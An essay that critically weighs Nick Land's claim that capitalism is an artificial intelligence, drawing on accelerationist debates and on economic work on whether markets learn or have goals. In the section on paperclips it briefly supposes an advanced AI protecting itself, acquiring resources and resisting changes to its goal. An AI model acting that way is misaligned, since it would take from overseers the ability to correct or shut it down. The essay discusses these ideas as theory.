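On Land's view, a seventeenth-century trading company and a future superintelligence would be early and late stages of one thing. Astronomers made a similar identification when they discovered that the morning star and the evening star are both Venus, since a single orbit accounts for both. Perhaps the closest comparison is a caterpillar and a butterfly, which look nothing alike but are stages in the life of one animal.

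*Capitalism Is Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the blog The Dangerous Maybe, argues that Land treats the claim that capitalism is AI as true by definition, although only future experience could confirm it. On this reading, if capitalism does become a superintelligence, people will look back and see that it was one all along. A reader replies in a comment that a tendency is not "some hidden identity waiting to show itself". Forces within capitalism may push towards AI, the reader says, but what emerges could change everything, including what capitalism is.

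I think the reader is right. Two processes can lead to the same result without being the same process. Biologists say that the caterpillar and the butterfly are one animal because they can follow a single body through the change. Land would have to trace a similar continuity from capital to AI, and *Teleoplexy* makes this difficult. He says there that an intelligence explosion might come through the US National Security Agency, and would then have "very distinctive features". He also says that a state, a company or a research institution might redirect the process or even abort it, perhaps to build a "friendly AI".

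Land calls such institutions masks for the process, or channels it runs through. But if a government agency could build a superintelligence with taxpayers' money and for reasons of state, then AI does not need capitalism, and capitalism is at most one route to AI, possibly the quickest. Competing private companies did build today's leading AI systems, but that fits this weaker claim as well as it fits Land's.

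### Would a superintelligence want paperclips?

Land also connects the two through what a superintelligence would want. The paperclip maximiser assumes Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Land rejects the thesis. In a blog post that Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, he opposes the idea that values are "transcendent in relation to intelligence", meaning that they come from outside it.

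Land starts from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's list of things that almost any advanced AI would do, whatever its goal. It would protect itself, acquire resources, use them efficiently and improve its own abilities. A paperclip maximiser has reason to do all of these, since it would make fewer paperclips if it were switched off or less intelligent. Land thinks that these drives are the only real goals, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would abandon the goal of making paperclips.

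If the main goal of every advanced intelligence is to become more intelligent, then AI and capital have something like a common goal, because capital turns profits into better machines. But if Bostrom is right, an AI's goal could be to make paperclips, obey its owners or prove theorems, and it need not share any goal with capital.

Land infers too much from the drives, because agents with different goals can still pursue the same means. A miser and a philanthropist both need money, but only the philanthropist gives it away. Land also argues that an AI that devotes everything to becoming more intelligent should outcompete one that diverts resources to paperclips. That may be true among many evenly matched rivals, but a paperclip maximiser could put off making paperclips until it had no rivals left.

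Land's most interesting argument is a thought experiment in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him vastly more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't foresee. Land thinks that if Gandhi refuses, he must trust something more than intelligence to guide him in doing right, and that no one can defend such a position by thinking. But Gandhi could also look for a safer pill, or spend a few years working out which of his values he is willing to risk. And even if he ought to take the pill, this doesn't tell us what a machine built to make paperclips would do.

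Negarestani has since become one of Land's harshest critics. In Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), he accuses Land of treating survival as a justification, so that "whatever wins is true because it wins". Bacteria that resist antibiotics can outcompete every other strain in a hospital without being right about anything. Similarly, if the most intelligent system wins, we may have good reason to expect such a system, but Land needs a separate argument for welcoming it.

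### Left, right and unconditional

The literary theorist Benjamin Noys named accelerationism in a 2010 book, according to *A Marxist heresy?*, and meant the name as a criticism. He was describing French thinkers of the 1970s who, as he read them, wanted to radicalise capitalism so that it would destroy itself. Land does not hold this view, though people often attribute it to him. A philosopher quoted in *u acc primer* remarks that Land likes capitalism and does not want to speed it up to make it collapse.

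Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams wanted to accelerate technology and leave capitalism behind. In their *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (Critical Legal Thinking, 2013), they argue that Land confuses speed with acceleration. Capitalism moves fast, but only within fixed limits, because everything has to make a profit. Companies fight over patents and release slightly better versions of the same gadgets. The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that people would eventually work three hours a day, but instead work has spread into the rest of life. Srnicek and Williams propose to take over the existing networks of production, finance and transport and redirect them to common ends.

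Srnicek and Williams point to Project Cybersyn, which the Chilean government began in the early 1970s to help manage state-owned industry. It combined economic models with a communications network that linked factories to Santiago. They acknowledge that Cybersyn and similar Soviet experiments failed, and blame the political and technological limits of the time.

Land replied that they had drawn a "wholly artificial distinction" between capitalism and technological acceleration. Anything that can keep acceleration going, he wrote, "will necessarily, or by essence, be capital". Land would therefore have to call a planned economy with no private owners, profits or wages capital if it doubled its computing power every year for fifty years. This protects his thesis from any counterexample, but only by giving up the ordinary meaning of the word, so "Capitalism is AI" would no longer be a claim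 about private property or markets.

A different problem for the left-accelerationists is that they can't point to an economy that did what they want. Their complaint about gadgets is also less convincing now that private companies have made such rapid progress in AI. Land may well be right that nothing else has driven technology as hard as capitalism. That is a claim about which system has worked best so far, and it could be true even if a better one is possible.

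By 2017 Land thought that left-accelerationism had turned back into ordinary socialism. He preferred a group of younger writers who called themselves unconditional accelerationists. They rejected both the left's and the right's programmes because they doubted that any politics could steer the process.

### Nature or policy?

Noys doubts that the process is as impersonal as this suggests. Johnson (2013), in *Dark Trajectories*, summarises Noys's argument that Land naturalises neoliberalism, meaning that he presents deregulation, privatisation and smaller government as facts of nature when people chose them. For example, Margaret Thatcher's government sold British Telecom in 1984 under an Act of Parliament, so its privatisation was a political decision rather than a result of capital escaping human control. In *Malign Velocities* (2014), Noys calls Land's position "Deleuzian Thatcherism".

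Land could answer that governments have less choice than they seem to. A country that shuts out investors may fall behind its neighbours, much as the mill owner who spends his profits on a house falls behind his competitors. But governments also shape competition between countries, through treaties, tariffs and controls on the movement of money. Noys's objection means that Land can't cite the markets of the 1980s and 1990s as evidence of what capital does when left to itself, since governments worked hard to create them, though it doesn't prove that people can redirect capitalism.

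Tuomas thinks Land focuses so much on capitalism's positive feedback that he neglects the negative feedback that comes with it, such as hardening national borders and the revival of traditional family values. Land had once taken this negative feedback seriously. According to the editors' introduction to *Fanged Noumena*, he described capitalism in a 1988 essay as a compromise that opens the world to trade while keeping people confined to families and nations. He was hostile to capital then, but later came to treat such confinement as mere resistance that capital would eventually overcome.

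Tuomas also objects that capital can't circulate without human labour, so workers can still interrupt it by striking. This shows that capital still depended on people when he wrote in 2022, but Land could reply that automation will end that dependence. Tuomas also thought that capitalist growth was more likely to lead to a climate catastrophe than to a technological singularity, the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence. The speed of AI progress since then has weakened that comparison. Climate change could still stop the process Land describes, but this would refute his forecast, not his claim about what capital is, since agents can also destroy the conditions they depend on.

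Tuomas also finds a paradox in the theory. Land says that capital lies beyond human understanding and pursues its own ends, yet he is confident about where it is going. If capital were so alien, it might just as well stall, or turn towards something unrelated to intelligence. Land comes close to conceding this in *Teleoplexy*, where he writes that only the process itself could fully understand what it is.

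## What do the images of time travel and war add to the argument?

Land often presents capitalism as a war in which the attacker comes from the future. In "Machinic Desire", a 1993 essay in *Fanged Noumena*, Land writes that capitalism looks like a part of human history but is really "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space". The invader has to build itself "entirely from its enemy's resources", so it needs people to make it. If this were literally true, it would fix two weaknesses in the feedback argument, because capital would have a definite goal, its own construction, and would act as a unit, as an invading army does.

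### A war story with dates

The essay opens with a scene from the film *Blade Runner* (1982) in which a man shoots the examiner who is testing whether he is a replicant, an artificial human. Land takes the replicants' side and calls the forces that try to screen them out the "human security system". Besides police and armies, this system includes public institutions, the family and even the self, because Land, borrowing from Freud, pictures a person as a tiny walled city that keeps out whatever would disturb it.

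"Meltdown" (1994) retells the story as world history, in which ocean trade and new methods of calculation set off a runaway process around 1500 that governments have been trying to control ever since. Commerce defeats the Holy Roman Empire, Napoleon's embargo on British trade, two German Reichs and the Soviet bloc. Land writes that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future" and dates the thresholds along the way: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. Each gap is half the one before, from 256 years down to one. If the halving continues forever, the remaining gaps add up to one more year, so the series ends in 2012.

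Alex Williams wrote in e-flux in 2013 that Land's supposed engine of innovation had run dry. A reader more sympathetic to Land could reply that a neural network called AlexNet had won an important image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, a win that many people regard as the start of the current AI boom. But anyone who looks hard enough can find a turning point in almost any year.

### What Land means by a time machine

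Land's fullest treatment of time is *Templexity* (2014), one of the two texts in *Visions of Futures Past*, by Land, Livingston and Greenspan (2024). Much of *Templexity* discusses the film *Looper* (2012), in which gangsters send their victims thirty years back in time for hired killers to shoot. Land points out that the gangsters are wasting their machine. They could put a gold bar in a vault, wait thirty years and send it back to sit beside its earlier self. They would then have two bars to send back, and 1,024 after ten trips. Land thinks a time-travel story stops being serious as soon as someone in it changes the past. "Real templexity cannot be time-travel," he writes, and he considers thermodynamics the strongest argument against time travel.

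That argument depends on entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, which tends to increase. A dropped egg smashes and never reassembles itself, so anyone could put stills from a film of it in the right order. Eggs can form in the first place because some systems build up order inside themselves by dumping disorder outside. Hens do this, and so, in Land's view, do cities and markets. A film of people gathering into a city looks like a film of a spreading gas played backwards, which is why Land calls cities time machines. He uses the word "templexity" for the tangled time of systems that build themselves.

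The resemblance to a reversed film shows that a city uses energy to organise itself, but gives no reason to think that its later states cause its earlier ones. A refrigerator also creates order inside itself by heating the kitchen, and nobody thinks that the future influences it.

Land finds a closer model of capital in the first two *Terminator* films. A computer system called Skynet sends a killer robot into the past, where engineers salvage its chip, from which Skynet will be built. Skynet is therefore its own ancestor. Land compares this with robots that make robots, and with Marx's circuit M–C–M′, in which capital comes to look like "the 'father' of itself". But in a real robot factory each robot makes a later one, and somebody had to build the first. Profits, likewise, can only fund later investment.

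### Did the future build the chip plant?

Readers disagree about how literally to take these images. D'Ancona, in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, finds "retro-causality" in Land's work, meaning that later events cause earlier ones. Moioli (2020), in *Pensare sull'orlo del collasso* ("Thinking at the Edge of Collapse"), attributes to Land the claims that the future is as real as the past and that it interferes with the present. Many philosophers accept the first claim, but the second doesn't follow from it, just as events in Tokyo don't cause events in London merely because both cities are equally real.

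Companies invest because of forecasts they already have, so the image of time travel, in which future revenue reaches back and causes the investment, isn't literally true. Suppose a company's managers and lenders forecast in 2026 that AI developers will be paying it $10 billion a year for chips by 2031. The company borrows $20 billion and starts building a plant. If a rival's design makes the chips obsolete in 2030, the revenue never arrives, but the company still poured the concrete in 2026. And if huge demand had been coming but nobody expected it, nobody would have built the plant.

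Teleology can work without causes that run backwards, because an end state can help explain a process that would reach it from many starting points and despite obstacles, as a torpedo reaches its target. On this reading, capitalism was heading for AI all along, whatever particular investors intended. "Meltdown" offers some relevant evidence, since commerce outlasted repeated attempts to contain it. However, the Soviet Union, one of the defeated powers on Land's list, did much of the fighting against the Third Reich, so commerce hardly won that war by itself. Outlasting empires also doesn't show that capitalism was heading towards AI. To know whether it reliably leads there, we would have to compare several separate histories of capitalism, and we have only one.

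Land himself didn't want the label. In "Machinic Desire" he says his circuits frustrate "both mechanical and teleological interpretation". In "Meltdown" he speaks of "teleonomy", which Tyler, in *The Future Takes Care of Itself*, explains as behaviour that looks goal-directed without conscious intention. Selection can produce such behaviour. Investors who forecast well have more money to invest next time, and those who forecast badly have less. The money only follows past success, but after many rounds it may look as if the future had determined who won.

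The third reading is hyperstition, a word that Land's group at Warwick, the Ccru, made from "hype" and "superstition". *Accelerationism, Hyperstition and Myth-Science*, by O'Sullivan, quotes the group's four-part definition. A hyperstition is an "element of effective culture that makes itself real", a fiction that works as a time-travelling device, a "coincidence intensifier" and a "call to the Old Ones", the monsters of H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. The main idea is that belief in a future can help to bring it about. Moioli reports that Land's example was the financial rumour, which can wreck a market whether or not it is true. In another essay, "Hypervirus", Land observes that anticipating a trend accelerates it. This describes the chip company well, because a forecast made today gets the plant built.

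Moioli insists that a hyperstition is more than a self-fulfilling prophecy, which works forwards from belief to event. He discusses William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), whose "cyberspace" resembles the later World Wide Web. He concedes there is no proof that the web's developers took anything from Gibson, so the novel looks like the web's origin only in hindsight. But if the developers took nothing from the novel, it did not make itself real, and people just noticed the likeness afterwards. The only part of hyperstition that can be true is the part it shares with ordinary self-fulfilling prophecy.

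Part of Land's thesis survives as a feedback loop. Expectations about AI attract money, which pays for chips and researchers, and their progress strengthens the expectations. One sceptical investor can't stop this, just as one calm depositor can't stop a bank run. But the loop depends on people's beliefs rather than an invader from the future, and those beliefs can change. Funding for AI research fell sharply in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, when results disappointed funders.

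Acting on a forecast can also make it false. If ten companies act on the same prediction and build ten plants, the price of chips may fall so far that none of them earns its $10 billion. AI developers would then have cheap chips while the investors lost their money. AI would advance as capital shrank, which is hard to reconcile with Land's claim that the two are one process.

People who want a different future can also use hyperstition. O'Sullivan describes how Williams hoped to use it for the left, by creating visions of life after capitalism that would attract enough support to help bring that life about. If belief can push history in several directions, Land's future is only one possibility.

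### Who is the enemy?

Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* interprets the enemy in "Machinic Desire" as mankind, but Land is less consistent about who the enemy is. In "Circuitries" (1992), he uses "Human Security System" for the American-led order that followed the Second World War, and he includes the corporation in it because corporations organise work by command. On that account, General Motors is fighting on the human side against capital. In "Meltdown", the enemy is anything that governs, on a large or small scale, and Land accuses Western Marxists of siding with fascism against deregulation. These enemies have little in common except that they hold something steady, so the image of war restates the feedback argument, with stabilising mechanisms like the thermostat as the defenders.

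Both armies in this war consist of human beings. An engineer who designs AI chips and votes for a party that wants to regulate them serves in both. People also don't share a single interest that an invader could threaten. When a chip plant opens, its owners and builders gain, but a nearby farmer may have less water, and a translator may lose her job to software that runs on the chips.

Land's later writing abandons the idea that humans are all on one side. *Speculative Whiteness*, a book about science fiction and the far right, discusses a blog post in which he divides humanity into "nerds" and "the masses". He claims that the nerds are automating the masses' work and will eventually break away as a separate species. The book traces his description of the masses to old white supremacist rhetoric. This picture is racist, and it also contradicts his earlier one, in which capital is at war with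 mankind as a whole.

The image of an invasion assumes that capital acts as a unit, which is one of the things a defender of its agency needs to show. But Land writes in "Hypervirus" that the war against security "derives its sole coherence from the unity of its foe", so if humanity isn't united, the invaders aren't either.

Wark (2017), in *On Nick Land*, notes another oddity: in Land's story, capital is the only real agent, and people can't form collective agents of their own. In practice, people act together through trade unions, parties and central banks. Wark also asks whether what Land describes is still capitalism. A new ruling class may have emerged that extracts information from the people who produce it, while its property rights hold back those people's experiments. That would be a conflict between groups of people, and explaining it wouldn't require an invader.

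### Just in time to be too late

If capitalism is an invasion, politics can only defend against it. Land declares in "Circuitries" that "politics is obsolete" and that people who think they can stop the process are even more stupid than they seem. Wark has a good counterexample in the internet. Land is hostile to "the cathedral", his name for the universities, media and political institutions that he thinks uphold progressive opinion. In the invasion image these institutions are the defenders, yet they designed and built the internet, and so created much of the territory that capitalism was to conquer.

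Land makes a better case in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, which the blog Obsolete Capitalism (2017) reposted. He argues that the time available for decisions is shrinking, although people assume they will always have about as much as before. As a result, public debate about acceleration begins "just in time to be too late". He compares the process to a hydrogen bomb, in which one explosion compresses the fuel for another. In his comparison, the expansion of modernity compresses the time for deciding.

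Tyler thinks there is some truth in this, and cites algorithmic trading and machine learning as technologies that have outpaced older political processes. If a legislature takes two years to pass a law and companies replace their AI models every few months, the law may apply to systems nobody uses any more.

But the time available for decisions can also increase. After the stock-market crash of October 1987, American exchanges adopted circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices fall too far. Under the current rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index normally stops trading for fifteen minutes. People don't have to react as fast as the trading computers, because regulators and exchanges decided in advance when trading would stop. Land also protects his prediction from counterexamples. In his account, accelerationism replies to anyone who proposes to act, "You're finally saying that now?",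 which treats every proposal as too late.

Spike Art Magazine describes accelerationists who see the process as something that has already happened, with a fixed future shaping the past. This is fatalism, the view that nothing we do will change the outcome. It fits badly with hyperstition, in which the outcome depends partly on what people believe. If officials become convinced that it is too late to regulate AI, they will stop trying, and their belief may make it true. Land's announcement of defeat could help bring about that defeat in the same way.

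Tyler's main criticism draws on the German critic Walter Benjamin, who warned against treating catastrophe as necessary for progress. Tyler argues that once capitalism is described as an inhuman intelligence that selects its own future, exploitation and dispossession start to look like necessary effects, and labour, law and colonial violence get less attention. This is a serious problem even in the small case of the chip plant, because a reader who accepts that the future built it has little reason to ask who lent the money, who approved the site or what happened to the farmer's water.

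### Writing for effect

O'Sullivan defends Land's essays against critics who look only at their concepts. He argues that the essays' style may matter as much, because Land wrote them as time loops, in which the future they predict is supposed to act on the present and so bring itself about. "Meltdown" also came out as a recording, on a cassette given away with a fanzine. In it, Land describes his tactics as "communications engineering" and says they have nothing to do with hope or prophecy.

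The essays may have had some effect. Kritik Bakış reports that by 2022 some people in Silicon Valley were talking about "effective accelerationism", and that the investor Marc Andreessen later published a manifesto calling for an endless "techno-capital upward spiral". So wealthy people were using language close to Land's. It is much harder to tell whether this changed how they invested, because by then AI systems were working well enough to attract investors who had never heard of him.

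O'Sullivan's defence also has a drawback. If Land wrote of an "invasion from the future" to change how his readers behave, the phrase may succeed whether or not it is true, so its success would not be evidence about whether capitalism is an agent.

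## Does a market have goals of its own?

The most plausible part of Land's theory is that prices gather information and steer investment. Economists studied this long before he did, and have worked out how a market can learn and whether its behaviour fits any single set of preferences.

### What the users of tin need to know

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, describes what happens when tin becomes scarce. Whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal, the price rises, and a firm that makes cans has a reason to use less tin or switch to something else. That raises demand for the substitutes, and then for the substitutes of those substitutes. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, although nobody ordered them to and hardly any of them know why it is scarce.

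Hayek argued against central planning because no central board could collect all the facts that individuals know. A shipper knows which steamers are leaving half empty this week, and a plant manager knows which machine is idle, but such facts go out of date quickly and don't fit into statistics. Tin users need to know only how scarce tin has become compared with other things, and they can learn that from its price.

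"The whole acts as one market," Hayek writes, and he adds that a single mind with all the information might have reached the same solution. His point is that the economy can do without such a mind. By "one market" he means that each good has one price everywhere, apart from transport costs. He leaves the goals with individuals, who use resources "for ends whose relative importance only these individuals know".

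### How a betting market learns

Markets can also learn, in a precise sense. The clearest case is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if some event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 60 cents then works as an estimate that the event is 60% likely.

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, worked out what happens when every trader follows the Kelly rule. This rule sets the size of a bet so that the trader's wealth will grow as fast as possible in the long run, if their beliefs are right. The further the price is from a trader's own estimate, the more they stake. Suppose trader *i* owns a share *w*ᵢ of all the money and gives the event a probability *p*ᵢ. The price *P* settles at the average belief, weighted by wealth:

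*P* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

If the event happens, each trader's new share of the money is *w*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ / *P*. If it doesn't, the new share is *w*ᵢ × (1 − *p*ᵢ) / (1 − *P*).

For example, Anna and Ben have $60 each. Anna gives the event a probability of 0.8 and Ben gives it 0.4, so the price is 0.6. Under the Kelly rule, Anna spends $30 on 50 contracts and Ben risks $20 on the other side. The event happens, which leaves Anna with $80 and Ben with $40, so their shares of the money have moved from half each to 2/3 and 1/3. If they bet on the same kind of event again without changing their minds, the price will be about 0.67.

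The money moves just as a person's confidence should under Bayes' law, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. If someone at first thought Anna and Ben equally likely to have the right estimate, they should give Anna's a probability of 2/3 after seeing the event happen.

The price can become accurate without any trader learning anything. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 traders with random beliefs that never changed. Over 150 rounds, the price followed the observed frequency of the event very closely, because money kept moving from inaccurate traders to accurate ones. The researchers also proved that the market's total error, on a standard logarithmic measure, is at most ln(1/*w*) more than any trader's, where *w* is that trader's starting share of the money. With 100 equally rich traders, the limit is about 4.6 however many rounds they play, so the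 market does almost as well as the best trader.

A market therefore easily passes the test of taking in information. It can even produce an estimate that none of its members holds, such as the 0.6 that neither Anna nor Ben believed.

Real markets give some support to the theory. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) analyses trades on the American exchange Kalshi in the month before the 2024 presidential election, using data supplied by Kalshi. The traders were 86% male, and half were under 30. Their money came from areas where on average 28% voted Republican, and people who traded once put 73% of their stakes on Kamala Harris. Yet the price favoured Donald Trump, who won, and it was more accurate than every poll-based forecast of the national race. Traders who made more than 5,000 trades each accounted for 79% of the volume. Among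 those with more than 100 trades, the direction of the bets was unrelated to how their neighbours voted.

One presidential election is weak evidence of accuracy, especially because all seven battleground states went the same way as the country. In 24 House races that attracted little money, Kalshi did worse than one of the poll-based models. Economic forecasts can be checked more often, because the statistics come out every month. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) compares Kalshi's forecasts with older kinds, and Crane and Strumpf cite it as showing that Kalshi's forecasts of inflation and unemployment are at least as accurate as the consensus of professional forecasters.

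### When the money goes to the wrong trader

Blume and Easley (2006) write in *The Market Organism*, a paper on financial markets, that "the market is a Bayesian learner." They were describing a model with special conditions. Its markets are complete, meaning that for each possible state of the world, people can buy a security that pays out in that state. The traders in their example are all equally patient and invest much as Kelly bettors do.

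When traders differ in patience, the market price can settle on the wrong probability. Suppose an event happens half the time. Anna now correctly believes 0.5 but spends 5% of her wealth every round, while Ben believes 0.6 and spends 2%. In Blume and Easley's model, Anna's accuracy gives her wealth a growth advantage of about 2% a round, but Ben's lower spending gives his an advantage of about 3%. In the long run Ben owns nearly everything, and the price settles at 0.6.

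*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that in incomplete markets, money need not go to the traders with the most accurate beliefs. In one example, an excessively optimistic trader saves too much and comes to dominate. Real markets are incomplete, since hardly anyone can buy insurance against their profession becoming obsolete.

Even when the money does go to the best trader, the market can be no better informed than that trader, *The Market Organism* concludes. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* adds that selecting the most accurate trader destroys the benefit of averaging. If one trader's estimate is too high and another's is too low, their average may be nearly right, but the price drifts away from that average as the slightly more accurate trader gets most of the money.

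Learning well also doesn't guarantee survival. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) proves that a trader can approach the right investment strategy and still lose everything to a rival who approaches it faster. It also shows that ordinary Bayesian learning can fail badly when conditions change. A market that behaves like a Bayesian shares this weakness. Suppose Anna and Ben start with equal money, and Anna gives an event a probability of 0.8 while Ben gives it 0.4. If the event happens ten times in a row, Anna ends up with 1,024 times as much money as Ben. If the event then becomes rarer, many rounds will pass before Ben's opinion has much influence on the market. Ant colonies have the same difficulty when a strong scent trail keeps them at a poor source of food.

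### Apples and pears

None of this shows that a market wants anything. When Kalshi's price favoured Trump, the exchange was not working to get him elected. The traders wanted to make money, and their trades produced a forecast that many of them probably disliked.

Economists infer what buyers want from what they choose. If someone buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another, they seem to prefer the first. A consistent buyer will not later choose the second basket while the first is still affordable. Economists call this the weak axiom of revealed preference, and they can apply it to a whole market as easily as to a person.

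Suppose Clare and David each have £4 to spend on apples and pears. Clare always buys two pears and spends the rest on apples. David always buys two apples and spends the rest on pears.

| | Apples £2, pears £1 | Apples £1, pears £2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clare | 1 apple, 2 pears | 2 pears |
| David | 2 apples | 2 apples, 1 pear |
| Together | 3 apples, 2 pears | 2 apples, 3 pears |

Clare and David are both consistent. Clare gives up her apple when prices change because her old basket would now cost £5. David buys no pear at the first prices for the same reason.

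Together, though, their purchases are inconsistent. At the first prices they spend £8 on three apples and two pears, although two apples and three pears would have cost only £7. At the second prices they spend £8 on two apples and three pears, although their earlier basket would have cost only £7. No single set of preferences explains both purchases. Neither person's tastes changed, but the change in prices made David better off and Clare worse off, so the pair's spending followed his tastes more closely than before.

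In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed how far this problem extends. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, explains their results for an economy in which people trade goods they already own. Excess demand is the amount of each good that people want at given prices, minus the amount they have. If every individual is consistent, total excess demand has three properties:

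1. It has no sudden jumps as prices change.
2. What people want to buy is worth the same, in total, as what they want to sell.
3. Only relative prices matter, so doubling every price changes nothing.

Debreu proved that these are the only properties total excess demand must have. For any function that satisfies them, there is some group of perfectly consistent people whose total excess demand matches it, as long as no price is too close to zero. Such an economy may have several sets of prices at which supply equals demand, and may not return to any of them after a disturbance.

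Kirman and Koch showed in 1986 that the result holds even when everyone has identical tastes and almost identical incomes.

These theorems show what can happen, and actual markets may be much better behaved. Kirman reports work by Hildenbrand and Grandmont in which a wide spread of incomes or tastes makes total demand orderly. But Grandmont's result doesn't require people to have consistent preferences, only to stay within their budgets. So order in a market isn't good evidence that the market has preferences either, because diversity among people can produce order without them.

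### The representative consumer

Many economic models treat all the consumers in a country as one representative individual. This is as-if agency, and Kirman thinks the representative individual deserves "a decent burial". A representative who matches the country's spending today may not match it after a tax change that helps some people and hurts others, so the model would then need a different one.

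The representative agent also needs strange preferences. In *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?* (2008), An, Chang and Kim built a model economy of varied households and tried to explain its totals as the decisions of a single household. That household's preferences had to be unstable or violate economists' usual assumption that each extra unit of a good is worth less than the last. In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv find that a representative whose preferences have the same structure as the population's can exist only under severe restrictions. Among other things, each person's benefit has to rise in proportion to what they receive, so that a tenth meal is worth as much as the first.

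Dennett's standard for treating something as an agent is how well doing so predicts its behavior. That standard counts against treating the market as an agent, because the desires attributed to its representative consumer may need revising whenever purchasing power moves from one group to another.

Kirman's most surprising objection is that a representative consumer can reproduce all of a population's purchases and still prefer situation A to situation B when every actual person prefers B. *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers* calls such a representative "Pareto inconsistent". At each set of prices, people buy what they like best among the things they can afford, and an economist then constructs a preference that would lead to the same purchases. The market never chooses between A and B, and the constructed preference for A does not push the economy towards it. The preference is therefore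 not a goal of the market, though it might look like one to someone who thinks capital is an alien will, since none of the market's members share it.

### Direction without a preference

Someone who thinks the market is an agent could argue from competition instead of preferences, since competition seems to push an economy towards profit whatever anyone wants. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, explains how this can happen even if nobody plans ahead. Firms that lose money disappear, so the ones that survive are profitable, whether their owners calculated, copied a neighbour or were lucky.

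He imagines thousands of motorists leaving Chicago on roads they choose at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Before long, all the remaining traffic is on that road. If the stations move to another road, so does the traffic, although no driver has changed course. Or suppose wages rise and every employer says he hasn't adjusted his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour have lower costs and survive more often, so the average firm ends up using less labour anyway.

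This is a good reason to say that markets have a direction. The shift in traffic even resembles an agent finding a new route when something blocks the old one. But selection works only on what people have already tried. If no driver had taken the second road, it would have stayed empty even after the petrol moved there. A chess program, by contrast, can find a move that nobody has played before.

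Alchian also stresses that selection keeps firms that make some profit, even if they could make more, just as a runner can win a race in which everyone loafs. He adds that trial and error can leave a firm short of the best outcome, like a nearsighted grasshopper that climbs to the top of one rock and never reaches the top of the pile. A firm that has lasted a century may also owe its survival to luck rather than skill. In an example Alchian takes from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

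Market selection differs from a goal mainly because its direction comes from outside. In Alchian's example the direction depends on where the petrol is, and in an economy it depends on what customers will pay for and what the law allows. If a government taxes carbon heavily enough, firms that emit less will survive more often, and selection will favour clean production as readily as it once favoured coal. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser would resist having its goal changed, but selection does not resist a change in direction. The owners of coal mines may resist the tax, but they are people and companies acting in their own interests.

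### Maximising what, and for whom?

People often say that the market solves a problem, which suggests that it has something to maximise. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), an essay by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, considers what the Soviet Union would have needed to calculate the best possible economic plan. The country made about 12 million different products in 1983. A coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so planners would have to count products separately for each place. With a thousand places, they would have to choose 12 billion quantities. Shalizi estimates that even if a computer could solve a problem with 12 million quantities in one second, the full plan would take about a thousand years, because the time needed grows much faster than the number of quantities.

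A market avoids this difficulty by dividing the problem among firms. Each firm works out its own small part and learns something from prices about what the others are doing. The result is only a rough solution, but no planner could have computed a better one. In a reply to critics, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), Shalizi says the difficulty is one of scale rather than principle, so planners can do more as computers improve.

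Even with faster computers, planners would still have to choose what to maximise. At some point making more towels means making fewer nappies, and somebody has to decide how many towels a nappy is worth. A firm can settle such questions by looking at profit, but an economy can't, because profits are money, and money is a claim on what other people produce. Shalizi says it makes no sense for an economy's goal to be "to maximize its claims on itself". If everybody had twice as much money and every price doubled, nobody would be any richer.

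The lack of a fixed measure of total capital is a problem for the idea that capital as a whole pursues its own growth. Adding the value of a steelworks to the value of a computer program requires prices, and prices depend on who has money to spend. A defender could reply that the growth is real, in the form of more factories and better machines, but combining these into a total also requires prices.

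Economic theory gives the market a kind of objective. Blume and Easley use the standard result that complete and competitive markets reach an outcome that a planner could have reached by maximising a weighted sum of everyone's wellbeing. The weights depend on what people owned to begin with, so the same market would have maximised a different sum if different people had been rich. Even in theory, then, the market's objective is made up of its members' goals.

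Suppose a tanker brings water to a dry town. One resident will pay up to £5 a litre to fill a swimming pool, and another needs water to drink but can afford only £2. The water goes into the pool. If the two swapped bank accounts, the thirsty resident would get the water, even though neither person's wants had changed. Shalizi writes that a market lets people register their needs only up to the limit of their money. He calls this an implicit choice of values, in which "the whims of the rich matter more than the needs of the poor". He blames gross inequality rather than exchange itself, and thinks markets would signal needs much better if people had roughly equal amounts to spend.

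Prediction markets weight people by wealth too. On Polymarket, a large betting exchange, the top 1% of accounts provide 79.2% of the money, according to *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026), which warns that risking more money does not necessarily mean knowing more. But a bettor who keeps making bad forecasts loses money, and therefore influence over the price, so the weighting tends to improve. A market for water has no similar correction, because being thirsty doesn't make anyone richer. The theorems about learning therefore give no reason to think a market will come to serve the most urgent needs.

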